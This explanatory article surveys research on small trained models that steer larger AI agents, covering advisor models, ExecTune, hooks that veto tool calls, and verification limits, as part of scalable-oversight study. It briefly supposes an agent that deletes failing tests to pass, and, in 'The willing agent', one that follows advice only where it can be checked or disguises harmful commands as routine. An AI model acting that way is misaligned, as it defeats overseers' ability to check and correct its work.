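# Can a small trained model reliably steer a more capable AI agent at runtime?

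## What it means for a small model to steer a larger one

In runtime steering, one AI model guides another while the other carries out a task. The steering model may write advice, draw up a plan, interrupt the work, forbid an action or reject a result. Much of the interest is commercial. Companies sell access to their most capable models but rarely let customers alter them, so a customer who wants better results has to change the model's input or what happens to its output. Training a small model to do this is fairly cheap. AI safety researchers are also interested, because they expect people to rely on AI systems that outperform them. They study scalable oversight, which means methods by which weaker supervisors, human or AI, supervise stronger systems, and steering a large model with a small one lets them try this now.

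### Models, agents and the loop

A language model is a program that continues a text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software converts the prompt, which is all the text given to the model, into tokens, whole numbers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model produces more tokens one after another, and the software converts them back into text. The tokens it produces depend on the prompt and on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. An "8B" model has eight billion weights.

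An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The program around the model, often called the harness, sends it a prompt, and the model responds with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs any requested command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Bolin notes that a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model writes its final message. The prompt grows with each call and holds nearly everything the agent has found out about the task. Anyone who can add text to that prompt, or intercept a tool request before it runs, can change what the agent does next without modifying its weights.

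Training changes a model's weights for every later task, whereas steering leaves the steered model frozen and acts on one task at a time. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (Cruz, 2026), a conceptual paper, uses a narrower definition, under which a runtime system has to follow the agent over many steps, take its history into account and intervene while it runs. This excludes tools that only record what happened and advice that a model writes once at the start. The wider usage is more convenient here because advice written for a particular task does the same job as a later correction and raises the same questions about what each model understands.

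### How a steering model learns

The steering model does need training. One common method is to train it to imitate examples of good advice. The other is reinforcement learning, which needs no examples. The model produces outputs, each outcome gets a score called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring outputs more probable. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) applies this to steering. A small model writes advice, the frozen model does the task with that advice in its prompt, and the quality of the frozen model's output becomes the small model's reward. The trainer doesn't need access to the frozen model's weights.

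Several steering models learned through a version called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning. Older methods train an additional network to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO instead makes many attempts at the same task and compares each with the rest. An attempt with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

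$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s_R + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward of the group, $s_R$ its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ a small number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets roughly +1.7 and each failure −0.6. Training then pushes the model towards what it wrote in the successful attempts. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the comparison teaches nothing.

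The signal is crude when the model gives advice many times during one task, because every piece of advice gets the same credit or blame. *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that searches for flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identifier when booking. After a failed booking, a reviewer might sensibly suggest better advice on both the search and the identifier, but only the advice on the identifier would have changed anything. The paper's method adds detailed corrections to GRPO and concentrates them where advice seems to matter. The advisor calculates how probable the agent's recorded response was with and without the advice, and the method learns from corrections mainly where the two probabilities differ widely. On BFCL-v3, a test of tool use over several turns, this beat plain GRPO by 4.2 to 6.4 percentage points. Choosing the same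 number of corrections at random lost most of the gain. This suggests that a good advisor has to learn the habits of the particular agent it advises as well as the task.

### Five places to step in

Suppose a hotel asks a coding agent to fix its booking site, which shows some overseas guests the wrong arrival date. The agent will search the code, open the file that handles dates, edit it, run the tests and report back.

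Before the run, a steering model has only the request and perhaps a description of the project. It might add a note that the database stores all times in one standard time zone, so the code should convert them only for display. Adding a note takes little compute, but the steering model has to predict where the agent will go wrong.

Between the agent's steps, the steering model has more information. If the agent has edited a file and three tests have failed, for example, the steering model can write that the same three failed before the edit. Agrawal and colleagues use their advisor at this point. Before each of the agent's responses, it either writes advice or abstains.

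A steering model can also edit the steered model's reasoning as it is generated. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and each token they produce becomes input for the next. A program that controls this process can insert a sentence about daylight saving time halfway through, or cut a line of reasoning short, and the steered model continues from the altered text.

Now suppose the agent requests a command that deletes the three failing tests. The steering model can refuse the command before it runs. Unlike advice, which the agent can ignore, a refusal is binding because the harness does not run the command. For the same reason, a mistaken refusal can prevent the agent from finishing a task that requires the command.

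Finally, the agent reports that the dates are right. The steering model can accept the answer or send it back with a note that no test covers countries that change their clocks. By this stage it has the whole record of the work, but it can't prevent any lasting damage the agent has already done.

Commercial products already allow intervention at most of these points. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has "hooks", points at which it runs a check of the user's choosing. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook can fire when the user submits a prompt, before or after a tool call, and when the agent is about to stop. The check may be a fixed script or a prompt to a second language model, which outputs a decision on whether to allow the step and, if not, a reason. If the check blocks the agent from stopping, the agent keeps working with the reason as its next instruction, according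 to Anthropic's guide to hooks. A hook can also send the event to a web address, where a team could run its own small model. Hooks can't steer the agent's reasoning text, because the one that fires while the agent's message streams affects only the display. Steering there requires deeper access to the model.

### Three meanings of "weaker"

People call a steering model weaker when it has fewer parameters, is less skilled at the task, or has less information about it. A model can be weaker in one of these ways without being weaker in the others, and much of the confusion about whether a weaker model can steer a stronger one comes from treating the three as the same.

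In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, a trained 8B model gave Gemini 3.7 Flash more useful advice than a second copy of Gemini did. Gemini, which was kept frozen, scored 57.8% on BFCL-v3 without advice. It scored 56.1% with advice from the untrained 8B model, 59.2% with advice from the second copy of Gemini, and 67.8% with advice from the 8B model after training. The small model also beat the larger advisor in nearly every other comparison, including those with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nothing suggests that the 8B model could have done the tasks as well as Gemini. Training made it better at advising, which is a separate skill, and the capability gap that matters for steering depends on that skill as well as on size.

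*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) focuses on steering an agent by giving it information it lacks. A capable agent for financial research may not know how a particular question should be handled. For example, if a company publishes only percentages for its revenue by product, the agent may fill a table with its own dollar estimates, when it would be better to report the percentages and explain that the company does not disclose the dollar figures. Koyluoglu ran the agent on practice questions under several strategies, had a teacher model with access to the grades write the advice that would have helped, and trained an 8B advisor to reproduce that advice from the question alone. On a public benchmark of financial questions, the advisor raised the share of answers that qualified from 52.9% to 56.6%. This was slightly above the 56.0% the agent reached in its own high-effort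 mode, and it cost 37% less per query than that mode. At runtime the advisor has less information than the agent, because it sees only the question while the agent can also open the company's filings. The advisor contributes what it learned in training about how this agent tends to fail.

Success on a simulated shopping site rose much more in the same work, from 3.8% to 23.2%, but the agent there was only a 4B model, so this result is weaker evidence that a small model can steer a larger one.

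The steering model can also have less information than the agent. For example, a model that approves commands may receive each command without the file it would change. A very capable model with only the command could still do worse than a less capable one with the full record.

### What "reliably" has to mean

A higher average score, the usual evidence for steering, is not enough to show that the steering is reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to make this point about AI agents in general. They measured 15 models for consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures, and found that recent gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. They exclude severity from their overall average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time can still cause a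 catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

For a steering model, four tests cover most of what a user would want to know:

- The average result improves: the steered model does better with the steering than without it.
- Harm is rare: the steering seldom spoils work that would have succeeded.
- The benefit survives a change of steered model, including a change to a stronger one.
- The benefit survives unfamiliar tasks.

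Steering can raise an agent's average score while ruining tasks the agent would have completed on its own. If an agent completes 60 tasks out of 100, and steering rescues 15 of the failures but ruins 10 of the successes, the score rises to 65 and steering looks mildly useful. The share of failures rescued is called the recovery rate, and the share of successes ruined is the disruption rate. Whether anyone should use the steering depends on what the ten ruined tasks were. Some training methods account for the risk of disruption. When no strategy beat the agent's default on a practice question, Koyluoglu labelled "change nothing" as the correct advice, so that the advisor would not learn to interfere for no benefit.

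The advisor models from Agrawal and colleagues do fairly well on the two tests of transfer. On four benchmarks they had not trained for, they raised the average score by 2.7 points with Gemini and 3.6 with Claude. The effect was uneven, and Claude scored 1.7 points lower with the advice than alone on one set of multi-step tasks. Advisors trained with one company's model also helped the other company's model, though less than advisors trained for it. Both steered models belong to their makers' cheaper lines, so swapping them tests a change of model more than a large step up in capability.

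### Reasons for hope and for doubt

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but confirming them only requires multiplying them together. Similarly, a steering model that could not write a repair may still notice that it breaks a test. It may also have information the agent lacks, as in the financial case, or make different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studied strong models trained on the labels of weaker ones and found that much of the benefit came from differences in what the two models knew. That result is about training, but the same logic applies to steering, where a second model helps most when its mistakes differ from the agent's. The paper also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, which could reduce this benefit.

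A deeper worry is that a weaker model may fail to recognise a solution better than its own. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models, most of them between 2B and 72B parameters, solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, and then had each model judge the others' solutions without an answer key. Verifiers were less likely to accept a correct solution when the problem was hard, and less likely to catch a wrong one when a stronger model had written it. Both trends make it harder for a small model to steer a larger one, because the small model has to judge a stronger model's work on hard problems. When the models writing the solutions were strong, replacing a 7B verifier with the much stronger GPT-4o could bring little extra benefit.

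Zhou and colleagues found that better solvers were generally better verifiers, most clearly on problems of medium difficulty. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on how much judging depends on solving. Across 11 judge models and 21 tasks, judges scored far higher on questions they could answer themselves, but much of that difference arose because the answers under review were also more often right on those questions, and the judges tended to approve answers. On average, they approved between 11 and 22 percentage points more answers than they should have. The link between answering and judging was weak once the analysis controlled for whether the answer under review was right. A small model might therefore be able to specialise in judging. But the study mostly used strong judges on weaker models' answers, which is easier than the reverse, and a judge that approves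 too readily will let a stronger model's errors through.

### The willing agent

Most experiments on steering assume that the agent tries to use the advice. In Koyluoglu's system, the advice is extra text in the prompt, which the agent can follow or ignore. It helps because the agent is trying to answer the question well. An agent with some other aim could ignore the advice, or follow it only where the steering model can check. A veto over actions depends less on the agent's cooperation, but the steering model still has to recognise a harmful command that the agent has made look routine. A gain in score from advice is therefore evidence that a small model can help a cooperative agent, but it gives little indication of how the same model would fare against an agent trying to get around it.

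## Advisor Models, which write advice for each task

Advisor Models are small open models, usually with seven or eight billion weights, that write advice for larger commercial models such as GPT-5. They are a simple case of a small model helping a cooperative one. A team at UC Berkeley introduced them in *How to Train Your Advisor* and presented a much revised version at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. The team doubted the common assumption that an advisor must be stronger than the model it advises.

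The idea of training a small model to write prompts for a large one is a few years older. In *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) trained models of 220 million and 750 million weights to give larger models hints, such as keywords to include in a summary. On a benchmark of conversations about hotel bookings and similar errands, training on 80 dialogues raised ChatGPT's combined score for task success and wording from 68.4 to 96.7. In *Matryoshka*, which appeared in 2025 as *Matryoshka Pilot*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had an 8B model write plans and break problems into parts. Training that model raised GPT-3.5's success rate on simulated household chores from 81.3% to 95.5%. On school mathematics, its lead over the best rival method was 4.7 points with GPT-3.5 but only 1.3 points with the stronger GPT-4o mini, which had little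 room left to improve.

### How the advisor learns

In the basic form of the method, the advisor writes advice after reading only the task, and the steered model answers with that advice in its prompt. The answer's score is the advisor's reward in GRPO training. This reward is noisy because the steered model can succeed once and fail the next time with the same advice. Averaging the scores of several answers for each piece of advice would reduce the noise, but the Berkeley team found the extra calls to the steered model too expensive. Even without averaging, an early experiment took 64,000 calls, from 20 passes over 400 tasks with eight attempts at each. These cost about $10 with a cheap model and would have cost far more with a top one.

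For tax problems, the team used a three-step version. The steered model makes a first attempt, the advisor reads the task and the attempt and writes advice, and the steered model revises its answer. The advisor's job is easier because it has a specific attempt to check, and it learned the tax task better this way than with two steps. This version requires a second call to the steered model for every task at runtime. Training can require fewer extra calls, because the team could collect the first attempts once and reuse them throughout.

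On software tasks, which take an agent many steps, the advisor gives advice at the start and again after every five actions, once it has read those actions and their results. This schedule is fixed, so the agent gets advice whether or not it is in trouble, unlike an agent under a critic that interrupts when it predicts failure. A longer interval makes training faster but gives the advisor less influence.

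The team also offered the advisor to the agent as a tool, so that the agent could ask for advice only when it was stuck. The most capable models rarely called the advisor, and the team could not train them to call it more often. This is a practical reason to give the agent a weak advisor's advice without waiting for a request. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studies the reverse, more common arrangement, in which an agent learns when to consult a stronger model.

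### Taxes, translation and software repair

The tax cases come from RuleArena, a benchmark that tests whether models can follow long, detailed rules. Each case describes a person's age, income, investments and filing status, includes the complete filing instructions, and asks for the exact tax or refund due. The advisor trained on 75 cases and was tested on another 25. GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% right by itself, 52.0% with advice from the untrained advisor and 76.8% with advice from the trained one.

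These changes are large, but the test has only 25 cases, so a gain of 12 points is equivalent to three cases. The scores are all multiples of 0.8, which suggests that the team ran each case five times. Repetition averages out the luck of a single run, but it doesn't make the cases more representative of tax returns in general.

The tax scores used here come from the paper's third version, which reports a 27.4% relative improvement for GPT-5.2, from 67.2% to 85.6%. Other published figures differ. The first version put the unadvised score at 56% and gave the advised score as 64% in the text but 72% in a table. The abstract on the ICML page for *How to Train Your Advisor* reports a 71% improvement for GPT-5.

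The translation test uses Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with so little written text that language models learn almost none of it in ordinary training. Each prompt contains a passage to put into English and sample translations of similar words and phrases from a single book. Much of the difficulty is in judging which samples are relevant. The score, chrF, measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's characters match those of a reference translation. After training on 200 passages, the advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8 on 50 test passages. An advisor built on Llama 3.1 8B, from a different model family, made almost no difference before training but raised the score to 42.5 afterward.

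In the software test, an agent repairs faults in Tenacity, a Python library that retries failed operations. For training, the team kept only faults that Gemini 2.5 Flash had repaired without advice at least once in five tries. The advisor was therefore learning mainly to speed up work within the agent's reach. An unrepaired fault earned no reward, and a repair in $n$ steps earned

$$R = 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \frac{40 - n}{40}$$

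with 40 steps as the limit. A repair in 20 steps earns 0.75 and a repair in 10 steps earns 0.875. Advice that brings the agent from 20 steps to 10 would therefore pay off in training unless it also spoiled more than one repair in seven. A rule of this kind tolerates a fair amount of disruption, so the repair rate matters as much as the number of steps.

The advice itself changed a good deal with training. In one task, a property called "statistics" returned unexpected data. Before training, the advisor gave a four-part plan and a sample fix, although it had seen only a description of the fault and none of the code. After training, it told the agent to look at how the property worked and gave one command that would find every mention of "statistics" in the code. Gemini 2.5 Flash needed 14.4 steps on average with the trained advisor, compared with 19.1 alone.

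### Moving the advisor to a stronger model

Because training takes so many calls, *How to Train Your Advisor* trained its advisors with cheap models and then used them, unchanged, with more capable ones. This directly tests whether a small model's steering still works when the steered model is stronger. The results differ sharply between tasks.

| Task and measure | Steered model | Alone | With trained advisor |
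|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini (used in training) | 64.8 | 76.8 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 85.6 |
| Kalamang, chrF | GPT-4o mini (used in training) | 33.1 | 45.8 |
| | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Software, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash (used in training) | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

The paper's abstract reports that the advisor cut Gemini 3 Pro's steps by 24.6%, but the fall from 31.7 to 26.3 is 17%, which is still sizeable. The 24.6% figure matches the fall from 19.1 to 14.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the abstract probably reports the weaker model's result by mistake. GPT-5, which came from a different company than the model used in training, saved only one step with advice, but it already worked quickly. It repaired 79.6% of the faults with advice and 78.4% without, so taking fewer steps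 did not lead to fewer repairs.

In translation, the gain shrinks as the steered model gets stronger, from 12.7 points to 4.9 and then 1.6. The three models score between 33 and 46 without advice and between 45 and 48 with it, as one would expect if the advisor has a fixed level of skill at Kalamang. GPT-4o mini makes poor use of the sample translations and gains a lot by relying on the advisor, whereas GPT-5 does nearly as well using the samples by itself. If the pattern continued, an even stronger model would gain nothing and could do worse by deferring to the advisor.

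On the tax task, the stronger model gained more from advice, with GPT-5.2 improving by 18.4 points and GPT-4.1 mini by 12. The difference between the gains is only about one and a half cases out of 25, too small to conclude that stronger models benefit more, but the advice clearly remained useful to GPT-5.2. This is probably because GPT-5.2, though far more capable in general, scored just 2.4 points higher than GPT-4.1 mini on these cases without advice. A tax calculation is long, and one misapplied rule makes the answer wrong. GPT-5.2 was apparently still making many of the mistakes that the advisor had learned to prevent, and it may also have been better at carrying out the corrections. The tax and Kalamang results are compatible if the benefit of advice depends on how capable the model already is at the particular task. GPT-5 was already good enough at Kalamang that the advisor had little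 to add, while GPT-5.2 still had room to improve on taxes.

### When the advisor does the work

In the first version of the paper, the team read through the advice and found that much of it consisted of complete answers. On tax and mathematics problems, the advisor often solved the whole problem, and the steered model repeated the solution or edited it lightly. On Kalamang translation, the advisor wrote several complete translations and the steered model picked one. The team called this over-advising and argued that it happened because reinforcement learning had turned the advisor into a specialist that outperformed the larger model on the one task.

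If an 8B advisor has become better than the larger model at tax returns, it is no longer the weaker model on that task, and its success is not evidence that weak models can guide strong ones. The best check would be to score the trained advisor answering alone. If that score matched the combined score, the larger model would be doing little more than repeating the advisor's answer.

Judging by the later tax figures, the larger model does seem to contribute. With the same advisor, GPT-5.2 got 85.6% right and GPT-4.1 mini got 76.8%. If both had just copied the advisor's answers, they would have scored about the same. GPT-5.2 may have rejected bad advice more often or made fewer arithmetic mistakes, and its better first attempts may have led to better advice. In any of these cases, the pair did something the advisor could not have done alone.

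Over-advising also has a practical use. Training a model heavily on one task tends to damage its other abilities, but here that damage is limited to the advisor. When the advisor should leave the work to the larger model, the team suggests using a prompt to forbid full solutions or a program to remove the answers.

Advice brought no clear gain in mathematics, where the advisor had little to add. The team trained a 7B advisor on 1,000 competition problems and tested it with GPT-4o mini on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The paper's first version reports 65% correct with advice and 62% without, a difference small enough to be chance on a test of that size, and other forms of the method did no better. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, and the larger model already has the relevant methods. In the tax and translation tasks, by contrast, the advisor had something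 specific to pass on because it had practiced with a particular set of rules or an unfamiliar language.

Even when the advisor has something to pass on, some of it is lost. Nobody outside OpenAI can train GPT-5 directly, so the team measured the loss with two open models from the same family. A 3B advisor steered a 7B model on Kalamang and raised its score from 31.17 to 38.98, while training the 7B model itself raised it to 42.38. Advice therefore achieved about 70% of the gain from direct training (7.81 of 11.21 points). Both methods were still improving when training ended. This is also one of the paper's cleaner tests of a smaller model helping a larger one, because the advisor had less than half the weights of the model it steered, although neither model is large by current standards.

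### Preferences the steered model cannot see

An advisor can also supply facts that the steered model has no way of working out. The Berkeley team tested this by asking for reviews of books and films on behalf of named people. Each person has a preferred length, between 10 and 1,000 words, that appears nowhere in the prompt. If the preferred length is $P$ and the review has $L$ words, the reward is

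$$R = \frac{1}{1 + |L - P|/P}$$

so that a 20-word review earns 0.5 from someone who wants 10 words. The advisor has to learn each person's taste from these rewards.

Before training, the advisor makes up users' preferences. Matei wants a ten-word review of *Frankenstein*, but the untrained advisor recommended 500 to 600 words because he supposedly enjoyed detailed analysis. Alex wants 1,000 words on *Titanic*, but it recommended three or four sentences. After training, the advisor recommended 8 to 10 words for Matei, with an eleven-word sample review, and 1,000 words for Alex.

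The first version's experiment used 450 training prompts and 50 test prompts. With the advisor, GPT-4o mini reached a reward of 0.96. With GEPA, which searches for one fixed prompt to use on every task, it reached about 0.47, no better than with no optimisation. The advisor did nearly as well when people differed in the reading level they wanted, or in whether they wanted worked solutions to include questions for them and several methods.

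A test with 100 people, each with their own preferred length, was harder. GPT-4o mini scored 0.62 without help, 0.63 with a fixed prompt that listed everyone's true preferences, and 0.85 with the advisor. A simple program that looked up each person's preference and inserted it into the prompt might do as well if someone had written the preferences down. The advisor is useful when nobody has, because it can learn them from scores alone. In the main experiment, the advisor's prompt told it to think about length. Without that hint, it reached only 0.749 after five passes through the training data and needed about 25 more to catch up.

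A more capable model still needs this kind of advice, because it cannot deduce from Matei's name that he wants ten words. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score rose from 0.433 to 0.836 with a length advisor trained on GPT-4o mini. But the advisor in these tests never has to judge the steered model's work or understand anything the steered model does not, apart from the missing fact. A small model can therefore reliably pass on private information without being able to supervise the model it advises.

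Koyluoglu found that an advisor could learn general rules about how an agent fails, but could pass on facts about a single task only if those facts were in its input. In the financial system, the whole gain disappeared when Koyluoglu removed the general rules from the teacher's advice. One of these rules was to cover every company named in the question in equal depth.

The shopping agent instead needed advice that included the details of each order. A general reminder to click every required option did not help, but naming the exact button for each option raised its score by 8.9 points in validation. The advisor could name the buttons because the shopper's instruction stated the size and colour. On a database-query benchmark, the advisor received the question and a hint but not the layout of the database, so it often could not identify which tables the query needed. Its advice raised accuracy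 by only 3.1 points. Giving the model the strategy that had worked best on each question in earlier runs would have raised accuracy by 11.3 points, but nobody could identify that strategy in advance.

### When advice does harm

An untrained tax advisor lowered the score from 64.8% to 52.0%, so advice from an untrained small model can do harm. Even if the advice rescued no failures, it must have spoiled about 20% of the successes (12.8 of every 64.8), and if it rescued some, it spoiled more. By the same arithmetic, the trained advisor with GPT-5.2 must have rescued at least 56% of the failures and spoiled at most 21% of the successes, though random variation between runs makes both limits approximate. The average score is equally consistent with a trained advisor that spoils almost no correct tax returns and one that spoils about one in five.

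Other work confirms that the problem is a lack of training in advising. In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, an untrained 8B advisor lowered both steered models' average scores on both benchmarks used for training. On four further benchmarks, it lowered scores by 2.4 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The largest drop was on airline customer-service tasks, where Claude's score fell from 87.3% to 77.3%. A larger advisor can also lower performance. When a second copy of Gemini advised Gemini on telecom support, the success rate fell from 91.5% to 83.6%.

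Irrelevant advice seems fairly harmless. The Berkeley team paired GPT-5 with an advisor trained on review lengths, tested the pair on mathematics, translation and coding problems, and found no loss of performance. GPT-5 could presumably recognize that a recommended word count had no bearing on an equation. Wrong advice about the task itself is harder to ignore, because the model has to detect the error.

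*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the effect of giving a model a candidate answer along with a question, and found that candidates that could rescue a weak solver could also mislead a strong one. Where the model would otherwise have been right, they cut the rate of correct answers from 76.3% to 22.4% in one comparison and from 100% to 40.8% in another. Averaged over easy and hard questions, always consulting a source that was right 80% of the time still lost less accuracy than never consulting it. But consulting becomes less worthwhile as the steered model improves, because the model has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to lose. This is a particular concern with over-advising, where the advice is itself a candidate answer.

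Training on the reward reduces the harm, at least on tasks like those the advisor trained on. Agrawal and colleagues applied the Berkeley recipe to their own tasks as a baseline for their more elaborate method. On BFCL-v3, the test of tool use, the trained advisor raised Gemini from 57.8% to 61.4% and Claude from 54.9% to 58.9%. On the four benchmarks it had not trained for, the average gain was less than one point. An advisor trained on one kind of task can still lower scores on another. On the airline tasks, Claude scored 82.7% with this advisor, better than with the untrained one but below the 87.3% it scored alone. The size of that loss is uncertain because there were only 50 airline tasks and the results varied between training runs.

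One remedy is to let the advisor give no advice on some turns, as Agrawal and colleagues did. In one run of their own training method, the share of turns without advice rose from 24% in the first 20 updates to 44% in the last 100. They also trained the advisor on turns where it had given no advice but should have. Without this training, scores fell by 0.6 to 1.7 points, so some of the advisor's skill came from learning when advice was needed.

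## ExecTune, which trains a small model to write plans a larger one can follow

A small model rewarded only for the larger model's score may learn to write complete answers, as the Berkeley team's advisors did. ExecTune, a training method from researchers at Amazon Web Services, restricts what the small model can usefully write. *ExecTune* (Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues, 2026) calls the small model the guide, the larger one the core, and the pair a guide-core policy. Training changes only the guide, which is Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion weights. The guide reads a problem and writes a strategy, such as a list of steps and special cases to watch for. The core, one of Anthropic's Claude Haiku models, reads the problem and the strategy and writes the answer.

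ExecTune aims to save money. Haiku models are cheap to query, and a guide that raised one to the level of the more expensive Claude Sonnet would repay its training cost over many queries. The steered model is therefore well below the best available, though it is still larger than the guide.

### Executability

Lingam and colleagues argue that such a pair depends on executability, the probability that the core can read a plan and carry it out successfully. A sound plan can have low executability if, for example, it relies on an algorithm that the core usually gets wrong. For a problem $s$ and a strategy $z$, let $q(s,z)$ be the probability of a good execution. The guide may write different strategies for the same problem, so its executability on that problem is an average over them:

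$$\alpha(s) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_g(\cdot \mid s)}[q(s,z)]$$

where $\pi_g$ gives the probability of each strategy. If the guide writes a plan that works 90% of the time in seven cases out of ten, and one that works 40% of the time in the other three, its executability is 0.75.

The paper then compares the pair with a larger, more expensive model, the teacher, and limits how much worse the pair can be:

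$$V_L - V_{gc} \le 2 H R_{\max}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_L}[1 - \alpha(s)]$$

Here $V_L$ is the teacher's expected total reward when it works alone, and $V_{gc}$ is the expected total reward of the guide and core together. $H$ is the number of steps in the task, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward available at any step. The last term is the probability of a bad execution, averaged over the situations the teacher would encounter, where $d_L$ is how often each situation occurs for the teacher.

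In a one-step task with a reward between 0 and 1, both $H$ and $R_{\max}$ are 1. An executability of 0.9 then limits the loss to 2 × 0.1, or 0.2. At an executability of 0.5 or below, the bound is uninformative because it is at least 1, the largest possible loss. The factor of 2 is unnecessary for a single step. Under the paper's assumptions, the pair behaves like the teacher with probability $\alpha$, so the loss can't exceed $1 - \alpha$.

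The printed bound can fail for tasks with three or more steps, because an early mistake can forfeit all the later reward. Suppose a task has ten steps worth one point each. The plan fails with probability 0.1 at the first step and never later, but that failure forfeits all ten points, so the pair loses one point on average. The formula averages the 0.1 over ten steps to get 0.01, which puts the limit on the loss at 0.2 points. Replacing $2H$ with $H^2$ gives a bound that holds, and in this example it equals the one-point loss. The experiments are unaffected, since every task in them has one step.

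Lingam and colleagues' bound relies on the strong assumption that whenever the core executes a plan well, it behaves exactly as the teacher would. A real core can write a correct program that is very different from the teacher's, and it can succeed where the teacher fails.

On the paper's own benchmarks, a good execution is a correct answer, so average executability equals the pair's accuracy. The claim that executability governs performance is therefore close to true by definition. High executability is also weak evidence that the core followed the plan. The prompt lets the core use its own approach, so a correct answer reached by ignoring a bad plan still counts as a good execution. Executability is more useful in training, as the principle that a plan should be judged by what this particular core does with it.

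### Training the guide

The first stage is imitation. A strong teacher model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 by default, receives a problem and its solution and writes a strategy. The core tries the problem with that strategy, and a program checks the result against the known answer or runs tests on the code. If the core fails, the teacher uses the feedback to revise the strategy, for a few rounds at most. The guide then learns to write the successful strategies from the problem alone.

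Lingam and colleagues also prove a guarantee for this filter. Suppose the core tries each strategy $K$ times and the filter keeps those that succeed in at least a share $\tau$ of the trials. If $A_s$ is the share of strategies kept, then for any margin $\eta$ the average executability of those kept is at least

$$(\tau - \eta)\left(1 - \frac{e^{-2K\eta^2}}{A_s}\right)$$

The theorem's lower bound is 0.73 with 100 trials, a threshold of 0.9, a margin of 0.15 and half the strategies kept. With a single trial, the bound can't exceed about 0.21, because a poor strategy may pass by luck. The procedure described for mathematics appears to use one trial per version of a strategy, so the theorem guarantees little there, although the filter may still work well in practice.

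The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, using eight attempts per problem. The reward is

$$\tilde{R} = I\left(R + \beta + \gamma J - \kappa\,[-\Delta R]_+\right)$$

$I$ is 1 if the guide puts its plan between the required markers and 0 otherwise, so a malformed plan gets no reward even when the core answers correctly. $R$ is the core's score, and $\beta$ is a small bonus for correct format. $J$ is a rating from 0 to 1 that another language model gives the plan, and it is 0 if the plan contains the final answer. $\Delta R$ is the core's score with the plan minus its score without it, and the last term is a penalty that applies only when the plan lowers the core's score. The weights $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ set how much $J$ and this penalty count.

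For example, with $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.2$, $\kappa = 0.5$ and a judge's mark of 0.5, a plan that leads to a correct answer gets a reward of 1.2. A plan that fails on a problem the core can't solve alone gets 0.2, and one that spoils an answer the core would have got right gets −0.3. The Advisor Models recipe does not distinguish between these two failures. A plan that leaks the answer loses only the 0.1 that the judge's mark contributes here, so leaking would still increase the expected reward wherever it raised the chance of success by more than 0.1.

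The penalty for doing harm is sensible, but GRPO probably weakens it by dividing by the spread of the group's rewards. If the eight plans differ only in whether the core succeeds, a larger penalty for failure widens the spread in proportion and leaves the advantages unchanged. The penalty has an effect only when format or the judge's marks also vary, because it then makes success count for more relative to them. An appendix to the paper summarises the algorithm with a simpler reward that has neither the judge nor the penalty. Nobody has published results for a guide trained without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

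### Results on mathematics and code

GSM8K is a set of school math word problems. KodCode is a large collection of synthetic programming problems with tests. The team drew 1,000 problems from it and kept a fifth of them for testing. HumanEval has 164 Python problems, which the programming guides had not trained on. The core model was Claude 3.5 Haiku for math and Claude 3 Haiku for code. Both models date from 2024 and were several generations old by late 2026.

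| % correct | GSM8K | KodCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide alone, before training | 73.39 | 47.47 | 71.39 |
| Core alone | 70.89 | 68.69 | 73.17 |
| Core with three similar solved problems | 75.97 | 75.25 | 68.67 |
| Core with prompted guide | 73.46 | 72.56 | 79.27 |
| Core with imitation-trained guide | 81.05 | 76.73 | 84.15 |
| Core with advisor-trained guide | 84.61 | 79.29 | 79.88 |
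| Core with ExecTune guide | 93.56 | 84.00 | 91.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 90.90 | 83.33 | 84.15 |

The ExecTune guide did best on all three. On KodCode it led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about one problem in 200, which is effectively a tie. On HumanEval it led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 12 problems out of 164 and the advisor-trained guide by 19. Lingam and colleagues report that the pair came within 1.7 points of the newer Claude Sonnet 4 at 38% lower cost.

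As with the tax advisor, the averages set an upper limit on the harm the guide could have done. On GSM8K, the disruption rate was at most 9% and the recovery rate was at least 78%. The disruption rate was at most 12% on HumanEval and at most 23% on KodCode.

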